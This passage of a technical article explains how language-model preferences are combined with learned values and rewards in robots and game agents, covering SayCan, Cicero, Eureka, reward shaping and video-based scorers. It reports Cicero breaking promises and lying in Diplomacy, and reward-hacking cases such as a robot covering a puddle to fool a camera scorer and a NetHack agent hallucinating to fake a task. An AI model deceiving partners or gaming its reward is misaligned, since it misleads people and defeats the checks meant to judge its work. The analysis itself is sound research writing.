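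The software also adds a skill to the plan whether or not the robot carried it out successfully. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the plan still lists it as picked up, and the score for carrying it to the user stays high because that estimate depends only on distance. The researchers acknowledge that SayCan receives feedback only through the current success estimates.

When SayCan was published, a language model could not move a robot arm directly. The robotics publication Understanding Robots reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions itself, though it has to pause for seconds between movements. Weighing a model's preference for an action against an estimate of the action's success is still a problem.

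### The general rule

SayCan gives its two scores equal weight. A more general rule includes a setting for how much each one counts:

$$\pi(a) \propto p(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The *prior* $p(a)$ is the preference of a language model, or of a network that imitates people. $Q(a)$ is the learned value of the action, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that engineers choose. The symbol $\propto$ means that the software divides each score by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. As $\lambda$ increases, the dominant influence shifts from the learned value to the prior.

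Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used this trade-off to build game players that were strong but still played like people. They looked for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the prior. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy favors actions to which the prior gives little probability. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

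$$\log \pi(a) = \log p(a) + \frac{Q(a)}{\lambda} + \text{constant}$$

and taking exponentials yields the rule. So $\lambda$ is a price, in units of value, for departing from the prior.

The rule reduces to SayCan's scoring when $Q(a) = \log c(a)$ and $\lambda = 1$. Since $\exp(\log c(a)) = c(a)$, the rule becomes $p(a) \times c(a)$, divided by the total. SayCan runs the top-scoring skill instead of drawing one at random, and dividing by the total doesn't change which skill scores highest.

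#### A worked example

Suppose the spill robot has three options. The language model gives wiping the floor a probability of 0.6, fetching the rag 0.3 and going to the sink 0.1. With the rag still in the drawer, the success estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With $Q = \log c$, the score of each skill is $p(a) \times c(a)^{1/\lambda}$, which gives these probabilities:

| Skill | Prior $p$ | Success $c$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
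|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the floor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | **0.50** |
| Fetch the rag | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 | **0.62** | 0.38 |
| Go to the sink | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.52** | 0.23 | 0.13 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the products are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.09, so the robot fetches the rag. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the rule raises each success estimate to the tenth power. The estimate for the rag falls from 0.8 to 0.107 and the estimate for the sink from 0.9 to 0.349, a difference just large enough to outweigh the language model's three-to-one preference for the rag. The robot therefore goes to the sink, the easiest action, although this does not help clean the floor. At $\lambda = 5$, the rule takes the fifth root of each estimate, giving 0.63, 0.96 and 0.98. These are so close together that the language model's preference determines the choice, and the robot wipes the floor without a rag.

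Fetching the rag scores highest for any $\lambda$ between about 0.11 and 3. That range is fairly wide, but it may be narrower for other tasks.

Because $Q$ is the logarithm of the success estimate, a skill with an estimate of 0 scores 0 however strongly the language model prefers it. If $Q$ were the success estimate itself, with $\lambda = 1$, the factor $\exp(Q)$ could range only from 1 to 2.72, so the learned value could never reverse a preference stronger than 2.72 to 1. In the example, wiping would score 0.663 and fetching the rag 0.668, which are nearly equal even though one action is sensible and the other useless.

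Jacob and colleagues measured the effect of $\lambda$ in a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages. Their prior, which imitated human players, predicted human moves well on its own but played weakly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined player predicted human moves about as accurately as the prior alone and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than a player that ignored the prior when choosing moves, and predicted human moves about 6% better. A small weight on the prior thus improved scores as well as predictions, at least against opponents that themselves imitated people.

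### When the preference or the value is wrong

If every success estimate is twice what it should be, the factor of two cancels and the robot's choice stays the same. Errors that favor one skill over another can change it. In the example at $\lambda = 1$, the robot chooses wiping once its success estimate rises above 0.4, because $0.6 \times 0.4$ equals the score of 0.24 for fetching the rag. If wiping's true chance of success is still 0.1, the robot has chosen an action that fails nine times in ten.

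In SayCan's drawer tests, the estimates of a skill's chance of success were far too high. The engineers had replaced the learned value for these skills with a simple rule that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer, however unreliable the skill was. Over 21 requests, SayCan planned correctly every time, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks, often because it failed to open the drawer wide enough.

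An estimate that is too low is harder to notice than one that is too high. If the value function wrongly gives an unusual rag an estimate of 0, the robot never tries to pick it up, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

The language model's probabilities also go wrong because they depend on how a skill is worded as well as on how useful it is. Ahn and colleagues found that misspellings and mismatches between "a" and "an" could cause problems, and that a prompt with too many examples about apples biased the scores towards apples. Renaming a skill can therefore change what the robot does, even when the robot's abilities and the kitchen stay the same.

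A language model can also rank the skills correctly but be too confident. Suppose a new model's probabilities are the cubes of the old ones, rescaled to add up to 1. The preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. At $\lambda = 1$, wiping and fetching the rag tie, as they did for the old model at $\lambda = 3$, because cubing the prior has the same effect on the ranking as tripling $\lambda$. If engineers replace the language model and leave $\lambda$ unchanged, they may unintentionally shift control between the components. A near tie is also a good time for a robot to ask its owner, but miscalibrated scores make near ties hard to recognize.

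### Cicero: planning picks the moves and the language model speaks for them

Meta's Cicero applies the rule to a software agent that must also explain itself to people. It plays Diplomacy with messages. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiate privately in pairs, and then submit their orders simultaneously. Promises aren't binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described the system in December 2022. It handles a turn as follows:

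1. A network trained on human games takes in the board and the messages so far, and gives a probability to each possible set of orders. This is the prior.
2. A planning algorithm predicts the other players' orders with the prior-times-value rule. It repeats the calculation many times, because the value of an order depends on what everyone else does.
3. The planner picks Cicero's own orders by maximizing $Q(a) + \lambda \log p(a)$. Dividing by $\lambda$ and taking exponentials shows that this is the top choice under the same rule.
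4. The planned orders for Cicero and for the player it is addressing form an *intent*. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message to fit that intent.
5. Filters discard bad messages.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message and submits its latest plan when time runs out. The language model that writes the messages has no control over the orders.

Other players' messages influence the orders by changing the prior. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. The planner withdrew France's fleet when England agreed and attacked when England replied with hostility. When England agreed on condition that France also leave two territories exposed, the planner withdrew the fleet but rejected the other moves because their value was too low.

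Cicero's value function came from reinforcement learning, in which its planner played against copies of itself and was penalized for departing too far from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that self-play without this penalty produced an agent that was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did badly in games with several human players, because it didn't follow their conventions.

#### Making the messages fit the plan

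The researchers had 12.9 million human messages from about 40,000 games, and to train the language model they needed to know which orders each message implied. The orders that players submitted were a poor guide, since players lie and change their minds. So the team trained another model on exchanges that appeared truthful and used that model to label each message with the orders the message implied. On a small test, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

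Experts checked messages written for 126 game situations. When the model was given intents, 93% of its messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model that received neither the intent nor the board.

The filters caught some of the remaining errors. One group of classifiers detected 83% of nonsensical messages. A second filter targeted messages that made the planned orders seem less likely. It caught 65% of these and discarded 24% of all messages. A third estimated how each message would affect the value of Cicero's planned orders, so that Cicero wouldn't, for example, warn a player that it was about to attack them. These filters resemble a shield, but they check only Cicero's messages and miss some errors.

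Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

#### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* quoted Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, as saying that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie.

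*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deception by AI systems, disagreed and accused Cicero of premeditated deception, breaking deals and telling outright lies. Its examples included a commitment that, according to the survey, Cicero "never intended to keep", and Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend. A later forum essay, *We Need to Talk About Cicero*, complained that Meta's article had flagged none of these incidents. That is a fair criticism of the examples Meta chose to publish, though the article did admit the general problem.

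Cicero's orders can differ from its promises for several reasons, and not all of them involve premeditation. The language model can write a message that doesn't match the intent, and the filter can miss the mismatch. The planner can also change the orders after the message has been sent. Promises about later turns are even less reliable, because the planner chooses intents only for the current turn and a network that imitates people fills in the later ones. An intent contains only orders, so it doesn't directly constrain claims about other things, such as the girlfriend.

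Nor does the planner treat a promise as binding. The only term that ties Cicero's orders to its earlier messages is $\lambda \log p(a)$, and its $\lambda$ was 0.003. Suppose that, after a promise, the prior gives the promised order a probability of 0.9 and a betrayal 0.01. The planner will choose the betrayal if its value is higher by more than

$$0.003 \times \log\frac{0.9}{0.01} \approx 0.013$$

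If the values are expected scores between 0 and 1, this is little more than one percentage point. The designers wanted Cicero to be free to depart from typical human orders when those orders were poor, but the same setting makes promises easy to break.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's communication more systematically, using 24 games between Cicero and people. They collected more than 27,000 messages, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), and counted a broken commitment whenever a player agreed to an order and then didn't submit it. Cicero won nearly every game but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players.

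This measure can't show whether any single lie was premeditated, because it counts honest changes of plan as broken commitments. It also relies on software that translates messages into orders imperfectly. But it makes the two sides easier to reconcile, since Cicero can break promises, as *AI Deception* showed, and still do so less often than human players in a game built around betrayal.

The study also tested how much the messages contributed to winning. It ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Success was measured in supply centers, the territories that count towards victory. Compared with sending random messages from old games, the best form of communication added 0.2 supply centers, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. No people played in these games, so the results don't show that messages are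 useless against human opponents. But they are consistent with a system in which the planner makes most of the decisions and the language model reports them.

### Choosing among sampled actions

SayCan can score every skill on its list, but a robot arm or a Diplomacy player has far too many possible actions to score them all. Systems for these tasks usually sample a few candidates from the prior and use a learned value to choose among them. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy player, for example, considered up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player.

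The simplest version, *best-of-N*, draws $N$ candidates and takes the one with the highest value. $N$ plays much the same role as $\lambda$. In the spill example, the robot wipes only if every candidate is wiping, which has a probability of $0.6^N$. It goes to the sink if that appears at least once, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^N$. With one candidate, the choice depends only on the language model's preference. With two, fetching the rag is the most likely result, at 45%. From seven candidates onwards, going to the sink is the most likely. Drawing more candidates therefore increases the influence of the learned value, including any flaws in it.

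Best-of-N uses only the order of the values, not their size. But the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate, and that problem grows with $N$.

#### A language-model agent in Diplomacy

The same combination appears in more recent work on language-model agents. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy, sets out the search with a value function from reinforcement learning and a slightly different formula:

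$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta \log p(a) + Q(a)\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ now multiplies the prior instead of dividing the value. If $\beta$ equals $\lambda$, both formulas rank the actions identically but give different probabilities. In the spill example with $\beta = \lambda = 5$, wiping gets a probability of 0.50 under the earlier formula and 0.80 under this one. An agent that always takes the top action behaves the same under both formulas. If it samples actions from these probabilities, the choice of formula also determines how predictable the agent is.

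#### Robot arms in 2026

*VGAS* (2026) explains why this approach appeals to robotics researchers. Many VLAs output a *chunk*, a short sequence of motions that the robot carries out without checking the result. Models trained by imitation have no built-in way to rank several possible chunks. A separate value model can score them while the VLA stays frozen.

*World-Value-Action Model* (2026) tested how much this helps, with a well-designed comparison. Every version used the same frozen networks and differed only in how it chose an action. On the hardest of four sets of tasks, called Long, the results were:

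| How the robot chose | Success rate on Long |
|---|---|
| One sample | 91.8% |
| Several samples, one picked at random | 92.2% |
| Several samples, highest average value | 93.0% |
| Several samples, best signal-to-noise ratio of the values | 93.6% |

Random picking is a control that separates the effect of the learned value from that of extra sampling. The learned value added between 0.8 and 1.4 points. On one of the easier sets, choosing by average value did slightly worse than choosing at random, at 96.4% against 96.8%. Gains this small take many trials to confirm, because at success rates near 93%, two equally good methods with 500 trials each would differ by a point or more about half the time. The robot also had little room to improve, so these results are weaker evidence about tasks that it usually fails.

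A value model must predict the effect of a chunk before the robot moves. *RynnValue* (2026) uses generated video for this. For each candidate chunk of 16 motions, the policy also generates 16 future frames, and the value model estimates how much the time left to finish the task falls over those frames. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) also predicts future images for each candidate, then adds up the estimated progress from one image to the next. Both methods can use a value model that doesn't process motor commands, but errors in the predicted images carry over into the value estimates. If the video shows the rag staying in the gripper when it would really slip, the value model gives a high score to a chunk that will fail.

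Imagining the future also takes time, about 0.8 seconds per decision in *RynnValue* even with only two candidates. That may be acceptable for wiping a floor, but it is too slow for catching a falling glass. As the spill example shows, having only two candidates also limits the learned value's control.

Other methods adjust a proposal while the VLA is still generating it. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) works with a VLA that forms an action chunk over several steps. At each step, the software uses a learned value function to make a small change that should raise the chunk's value. The robot can therefore perform a motion that the VLA would have been unlikely to sample by itself.

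#### Looking several actions ahead

*Tree search* extends the choice to sequences of actions. It explores one branch at a time, and at each state $s$ follows the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + w\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a) + 1}$$

$N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried that action, and $w$ is a constant that engineers set. The second term is large for actions that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried. As the search tries an action more often, that term shrinks and the value matters more. Jacob and colleagues point out that the result approximates the same trade-off between value and prior, with $w$ in the role of $\lambda$.

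In their chess experiments, a network that imitates strong amateurs predicted 53.2% of the amateurs' moves. Adding search with $w = 2$ raised this to 54.3%, but $w = 0.5$, which gives the prior less influence, lowered it to 52.4%.

Using tree search to add a learned value to robot control has been less successful. In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) started with a search guided by a VLA's own preferences and by visit counts, with no learned value to correct the VLA when it favored a bad action. They trained a small value function on recordings of the VLA's successes and failures and added it to the search. At the default amount of search, the new version only matched the old one overall across five sets of tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark for robot arms.

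Their analysis suggests why. In many of the difficult failures, the search ran out of time at the first decision, where the predicted values of the options were nearly the same. When all the values are equal, the factor $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ is the same for every option, so the prior alone determines the choice, whatever the value of $\lambda$. A learned value can override the language-based model only where it differs between good and bad actions.

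## The language model supplies the reward

A language model can also influence a robot during training by supplying the reward the robot learns from. Reinforcement learning then finds the actions, so the language model controls the robot only through the reward.

Language models can supply the reward in two ways. A language model can write the reward function as program code, which stays fixed while a policy trains, or a vision-language model can score the robot's attempts throughout training. People can read and correct reward code, but the code needs exact quantities, such as the position of a rag, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A vision-language model needs only video, but people can't find out what it will reward by reading its neural network.

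### Eureka: write, train, read the statistics, rewrite

Rewards are hard to write by hand. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka hands the trial and error to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code. It writes 16 reward functions in Python.
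2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each reward function that runs.
3. A *fitness function*, which people wrote, measures how well each policy does the task.
4. The software adds the best reward function to the prompt, along with statistics that show how the fitness and each component of the reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers ran five searches for each task, each with five rounds of 16 reward functions. Testing all $5 \times 5 \times 16 = 400$ reward functions per task is practical only in a fast simulator.

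The statistics help because a fitness score can't show which part of a reward isn't working. If the component for turning an object stays flat throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, average performance on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because 83% is 24 tasks, and they describe Eureka as better than or on par with the experts on 24. The learning algorithm used settings that suited the experts' rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of choosing its best reward with the same fitness function that determined the final result.

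Eureka also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then practiced the spinning sequence with the same reward. A policy that practiced only the spinning sequence never completed a full cycle.

In Eureka, people still control the goal through the fitness function, and a reward function is kept only if the policy trained with it scores well on that fitness function. In Anthropic's tests, by comparison, language models trained robot policies themselves.

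### Language to Rewards: changing the reward changes the motion at once

*Eureka* needs a new training run whenever the reward changes. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) avoids this by leaving out the learner. Its reward has a fixed form:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty, and $w_i$ weights that penalty. If the robot should raise its body, for example, $r_i$ can be its current height minus the desired height. The language model fills in the targets and weights. A motion controller, MuJoCo MPC, then searches directly for the sequence of actions with the highest reward.

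If the owner of such a robot complains that its arm is moving too close to a lamp, the language model can change a weight in the reward, and the controller will use the new weight in its next search. However, the language model can adjust only the terms that engineers have defined, and the controller needs a good enough model of the physics for its search.

Ma and colleagues compared this kind of template with Eureka's free-form code. The template did about as well on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on complex ones, such as handling objects with robot hands. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies on both kinds of reward, so the result is evidence about the template, not the motion controller.

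### Learning a skill that the planner lacks

*Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models both to identify a missing skill and to write the reward for learning it. The system starts with a *symbolic planner*, a conventional program that searches for a sequence of *operators* leading to a goal. An operator is an action with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. The planner fails if a new object requires an operator it doesn't have. In the hardest test, a coffee-making robot needs a pod from a closed drawer but has no operators for opening the drawer or taking the pod out.

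OpenAI's o3 makes five proposals for a missing operator, and the software keeps the most common one. The planner checks whether it can reach the goal with the new operator. If it can't, the search continues from the states it can now reach. The language model also lists the operator's effects in order, such as holding the drawer's handle and then having the drawer open. These effects become subgoals for a reinforcement learner.

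A smaller model, o4-mini, writes three candidate reward functions for the subgoals. Each returns a progress score between −1 and 1, based, for example, on how far the handle has moved from the cabinet since the last step. A separate learner trains on each candidate, and the software drops the worst every 200,000 steps.

The system found the missing operators in all 10 runs of three tests and in 7 of 10 runs of the drawer test. A rival method, which waits for a learner to find a solution by chance, succeeded in all 10 runs of the easiest test and in none of the others. The new skills succeeded 89% to 100% of the time, but when the learner was rewarded only for complete success, it never got above 14%. All of these tests were in simulation.

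The language model's reward function measures progress, while a hand-written rule determines success. The rule checks the simulator's exact state to see whether the robot has met the subgoal without disturbing other objects. A bad reward function can therefore waste training time, but it can't make a failure count as a success. On a real robot, a vision system would have to make this check, and it could be wrong.

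The size of the rewards also matters. In the published algorithm, holding the handle earns a bonus of 10 at every step, or 110 if the drawer is also open. Opening the drawer is clearly better if the episode continues afterward, but if the episode ended as soon as the drawer opened, a robot could earn more by holding the handle for 12 steps than by opening the drawer at once.

### How a small bonus can outweigh the task

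Suppose the spill robot first has to pick up the cup that tipped over. It earns 1 for picking up the cup, which ends the episode. To speed up learning, a language model adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step the gripper spends near the cup. With a discount rate of 0.99, hovering there forever is worth

$$0.1 + 0.1(0.99) + 0.1(0.99)^2 + \cdots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10$$

This is ten times the reward for finishing. If the robot hovers for $n$ steps and then picks up the cup, its return is

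$$10\,(1 - 0.99^n) + 0.99^n = 10 - 9(0.99)^n$$

which increases with $n$. Picking up the cup immediately is worth 1, and waiting 100 steps first is worth about 6.7. Even with a time limit, the robot does best by finishing at the last moment. Only a bonus below 0.01 per step would make finishing immediately the best choice.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favor delay. A one-time bonus can't accumulate, but it can still change which behavior earns the most. The problem long predates language models. In 1998, Randlov and Alstrom rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely.

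#### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give a learner hints without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state $s$ a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which is usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

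$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the potential is 0.5 near the cup, 0 elsewhere, and 0 once the episode has ended. The robot then receives these rewards:

| Step | Reward with the 0.1 bonus | Reward with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the cup | 0.1 | 0.495 |
| Stays near the cup | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Moves away from the cup | 0 | −0.5 |
| Picks up the cup | 1 | 0.5 |

Approaching the cup still earns a reward, but staying there brings a small penalty. For an agent that starts near the cup, hovering forever is worth $-0.005/0.01 = -0.5$, and picking up the cup is worth 0.5. The difference is 1, the same as without the hint.

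This works for any potential, because nearly all the extra terms cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final potential is 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but that no policy can raise its total return by going around it. The final potential must be 0 because otherwise the reward depends on where and when the episode ends.

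*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to supply the potential. The best policy stays the same even if the model's estimates are wrong or change during training. The model therefore affects how the learner explores without changing the goal defined by the original reward.

#### What shaping does not fix

Shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so it also preserves any faults in that reward. For example, a robot could still earn a camera-based reward by hiding a puddle under a towel instead of cleaning it up.

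The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot learns the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. It can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good those estimates are. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), how much shaping helps also depends on the learner's initial values and the original reward. Adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more useful without changing which states it favors.

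Engineers can't always convert an existing reward into this form either. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method meant to convert any reward, and a later proof that the conversion can change the best policy. Language models usually write ordinary bonuses and penalties, which aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and neither are most rewards that people write. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler, direct shaping. The hovering calculation is therefore a useful check on any per-step reward.

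### Scoring the robot's behavior from video

A robot in a real kitchen has no simulator to provide the exact position of a cup. A vision-language model can instead evaluate the robot's attempts from video in one of three ways.

A *similarity score* compares the video with the instruction. One network turns the video into a list of numbers $u$, and another turns the instruction into a list $v$ of the same length. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

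$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The score is 1 when both lists point in the same direction. It takes little computation, but Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that it often fails to detect when a video doesn't match its instruction. The scores stayed high when they reversed videos, negated instructions, swapped the order of two tasks or cut off the second one. A score like this could reward a robot for rinsing the rag before wiping the floor, or for picking up the rag and stopping.

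With a *pairwise preference*, the model chooses the better of two attempts, $A$ and $B$. Engineers can then train a reward $R$ to predict its choices, for example with

$$P(A \text{ is better than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Comparing two outcomes is often easier than giving each an absolute score, especially when both are failures. But a ranking doesn't determine the size of the rewards. Suppose picking up the cup ranks above hovering, and hovering ranks above staying away. A hovering bonus of 0.1 and one of 0.001 both fit this ranking, but only the larger one makes the robot hover forever.

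A *progress estimate* measures how much of the task the robot has completed. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for perfect completion. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the paper creates failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure if the instruction is changed to "clean the pot". The paper also cuts successful videos short to show partial progress.

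#### How accurate the scorers are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes with scores that people had checked. Their own RoboReward 8B did best, with scores that were off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the planner in Google's 1.5 system, ranked 11th at 0.906. Accuracy also varied between robots, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 points on one set of two-armed tasks. The ranking dates from January 2026 and excludes later models.

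*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings, including many failures. The scorer estimates progress and success at each frame, and it also learned to choose the better of two attempts. Some training videos ran partly backwards, which taught it to lower its estimate when a robot undoes its own work.

Their experiments show why tracking progress in successful videos is a poor test of a scorer. On new robots and scenes, the estimates of a version trained only on progress had a correlation of 0.93 with the time elapsed in successful videos. But that version scored only 0.31 at ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Adding comparisons raised this score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the correlation hardly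 changed. The ranking matters because a learner produces mostly failures at first and needs a scorer that can tell those failures apart.

#### What happens when robots learn from the scores

Both teams used their scorers to train real robot arms. The learning algorithm, DSRL, steers a pre-trained policy without having to teach the robot to move from scratch. Success rates come from 20 trials each:

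| Task | Before training | Human reward | RoboReward | Other scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy on a towel (Lee and colleagues) | 5% | 75% | 50% | 10%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
| Open a drawer (Lee and colleagues) | 10% | 90% | 80% | 45%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
| One-stage task (Liang and colleagues) | 20% | Not tested | 55% | 85%, Robometer |
| Two-stage task (Liang and colleagues) | 20% | Not tested | 20% | 70%, Robometer |

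These gains are large, and Robometer's gain on the one-stage task took at most 45 minutes of training. The smaller gaps are less certain. On the toy task, the success rates of 50% and 75% represent 10 and 15 successes in 20 trials each, a difference that could be luck. The two teams also used different tasks and starting policies, and Liang and colleagues tested the smaller version of RoboReward.

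In a simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a scorer's accuracy and how well a robot learned from its scores. But average error doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. A scorer that gives failures one point too many can have the same average error as one that gives successes one point too few, and the two affect a learner very differently.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, the scoring model RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. RoboReward also determined when an episode ended, so the high score both rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it. Using one model for both reward and stopping removes a chance to catch its errors.

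### Why false positives hurt more than missed successes

A *false positive* is a reward for a failed attempt. False positives do a lot of damage early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose the spill robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds 10 times. A scorer that recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures gives 9 rewards for successes and about 20 for failures. Its judgments are right 98% of the time, but more than two-thirds of its rewards are for failures.

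The learner then repeats whatever earned a reward. Suppose the robot can cover the puddle with a towel in 95% of attempts, and the scorer accepts a covered puddle as clean 60% of the time. Covering the puddle earns an average reward of $0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.57$ per attempt. If wiping works half the time and the scorer recognizes 90% of successes, wiping earns $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, so the robot learns to cover the puddle. If the scorer instead missed half of all successes but never accepted a failure, wiping would earn 0.25 and covering the puddle would earn nothing. The robot would then learn to wipe, though more slowly.

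Huang and colleagues tested this difference in three video games that rarely give a reward. They made two faulty versions of a perfect scorer. One failed to reward some of the correct states. The other rewarded every correct state but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 in some wrong places. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because the first version removed rewards from a share of the correct states, while the second added them to a share of the whole map. The researchers also acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the effect.

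Their theoretical explanation treats the scorer's reward as an estimate of future reward. If this estimate never exceeds the true optimum, the limit they can prove on the learner's loss stays the same. A false positive makes the estimate too high, and a single overestimate can break that condition.

In all three games, agents with realistic scorers based on similarity did worse than agents with no extra reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

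To fix this, the researchers give a reward only when the score passes a high threshold, and only once per instruction. They also reduce rewards that occur too often. In a navigation game, these changes raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 37.5. In *Crafter*, a survival game, they lowered it from 9.4 to 8.0. Stricter rules can remove useful rewards along with false ones.

The problem has persisted with newer scorers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using only rewards from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model overestimated success when asked for a yes-or-no answer. Counting an attempt as successful only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 greatly reduced false positives among 40 human-labeled attempts.

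Missed successes can still seriously harm learning if they always occur in the same situation. If a scorer never classifies a floor with dark tiles as dry, a robot in a kitchen with that floor gets no reward to learn from.

### Motif: two reasonable rewards with an unwanted result

A reward can also seem fine until engineers combine it with another. *Motif* (2023) used a language model's preferences between game events to train a reward for *NetHack*, a long and difficult dungeon game. With this reward alone, the agent played much as a person might, killing monsters, gaining experience and surviving longer.

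One of the game's tasks is to find a character called the Oracle, and the game rewards the agent for standing next to her. When the researchers added this reward to the language model's, the agent earned it without finding her. It killed and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters appear to change, and then stayed near one until it looked like the Oracle. The game counted the task as complete because it checked what the screen displayed.

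*Motif* calls this misalignment by composition. The loophole was in the game's reward, but the agent had to survive for thousands of steps to exploit it, and the language model's reward made it good at surviving. Testing either reward alone would have missed the problem. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have removed the loophole, because it preserves any loopholes in the original reward.

The same could happen to the spill robot. A reward for a floor that looks clean on camera might seem safe while the robot is too clumsy to handle a towel. If engineers add a reward for handling cloth skillfully, the robot may become able to cover the puddle neatly with the towel. They therefore need to test the combined reward and retest it when the robot's skills improve.

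### Catching and correcting a bad reward

#### Measuring success separately

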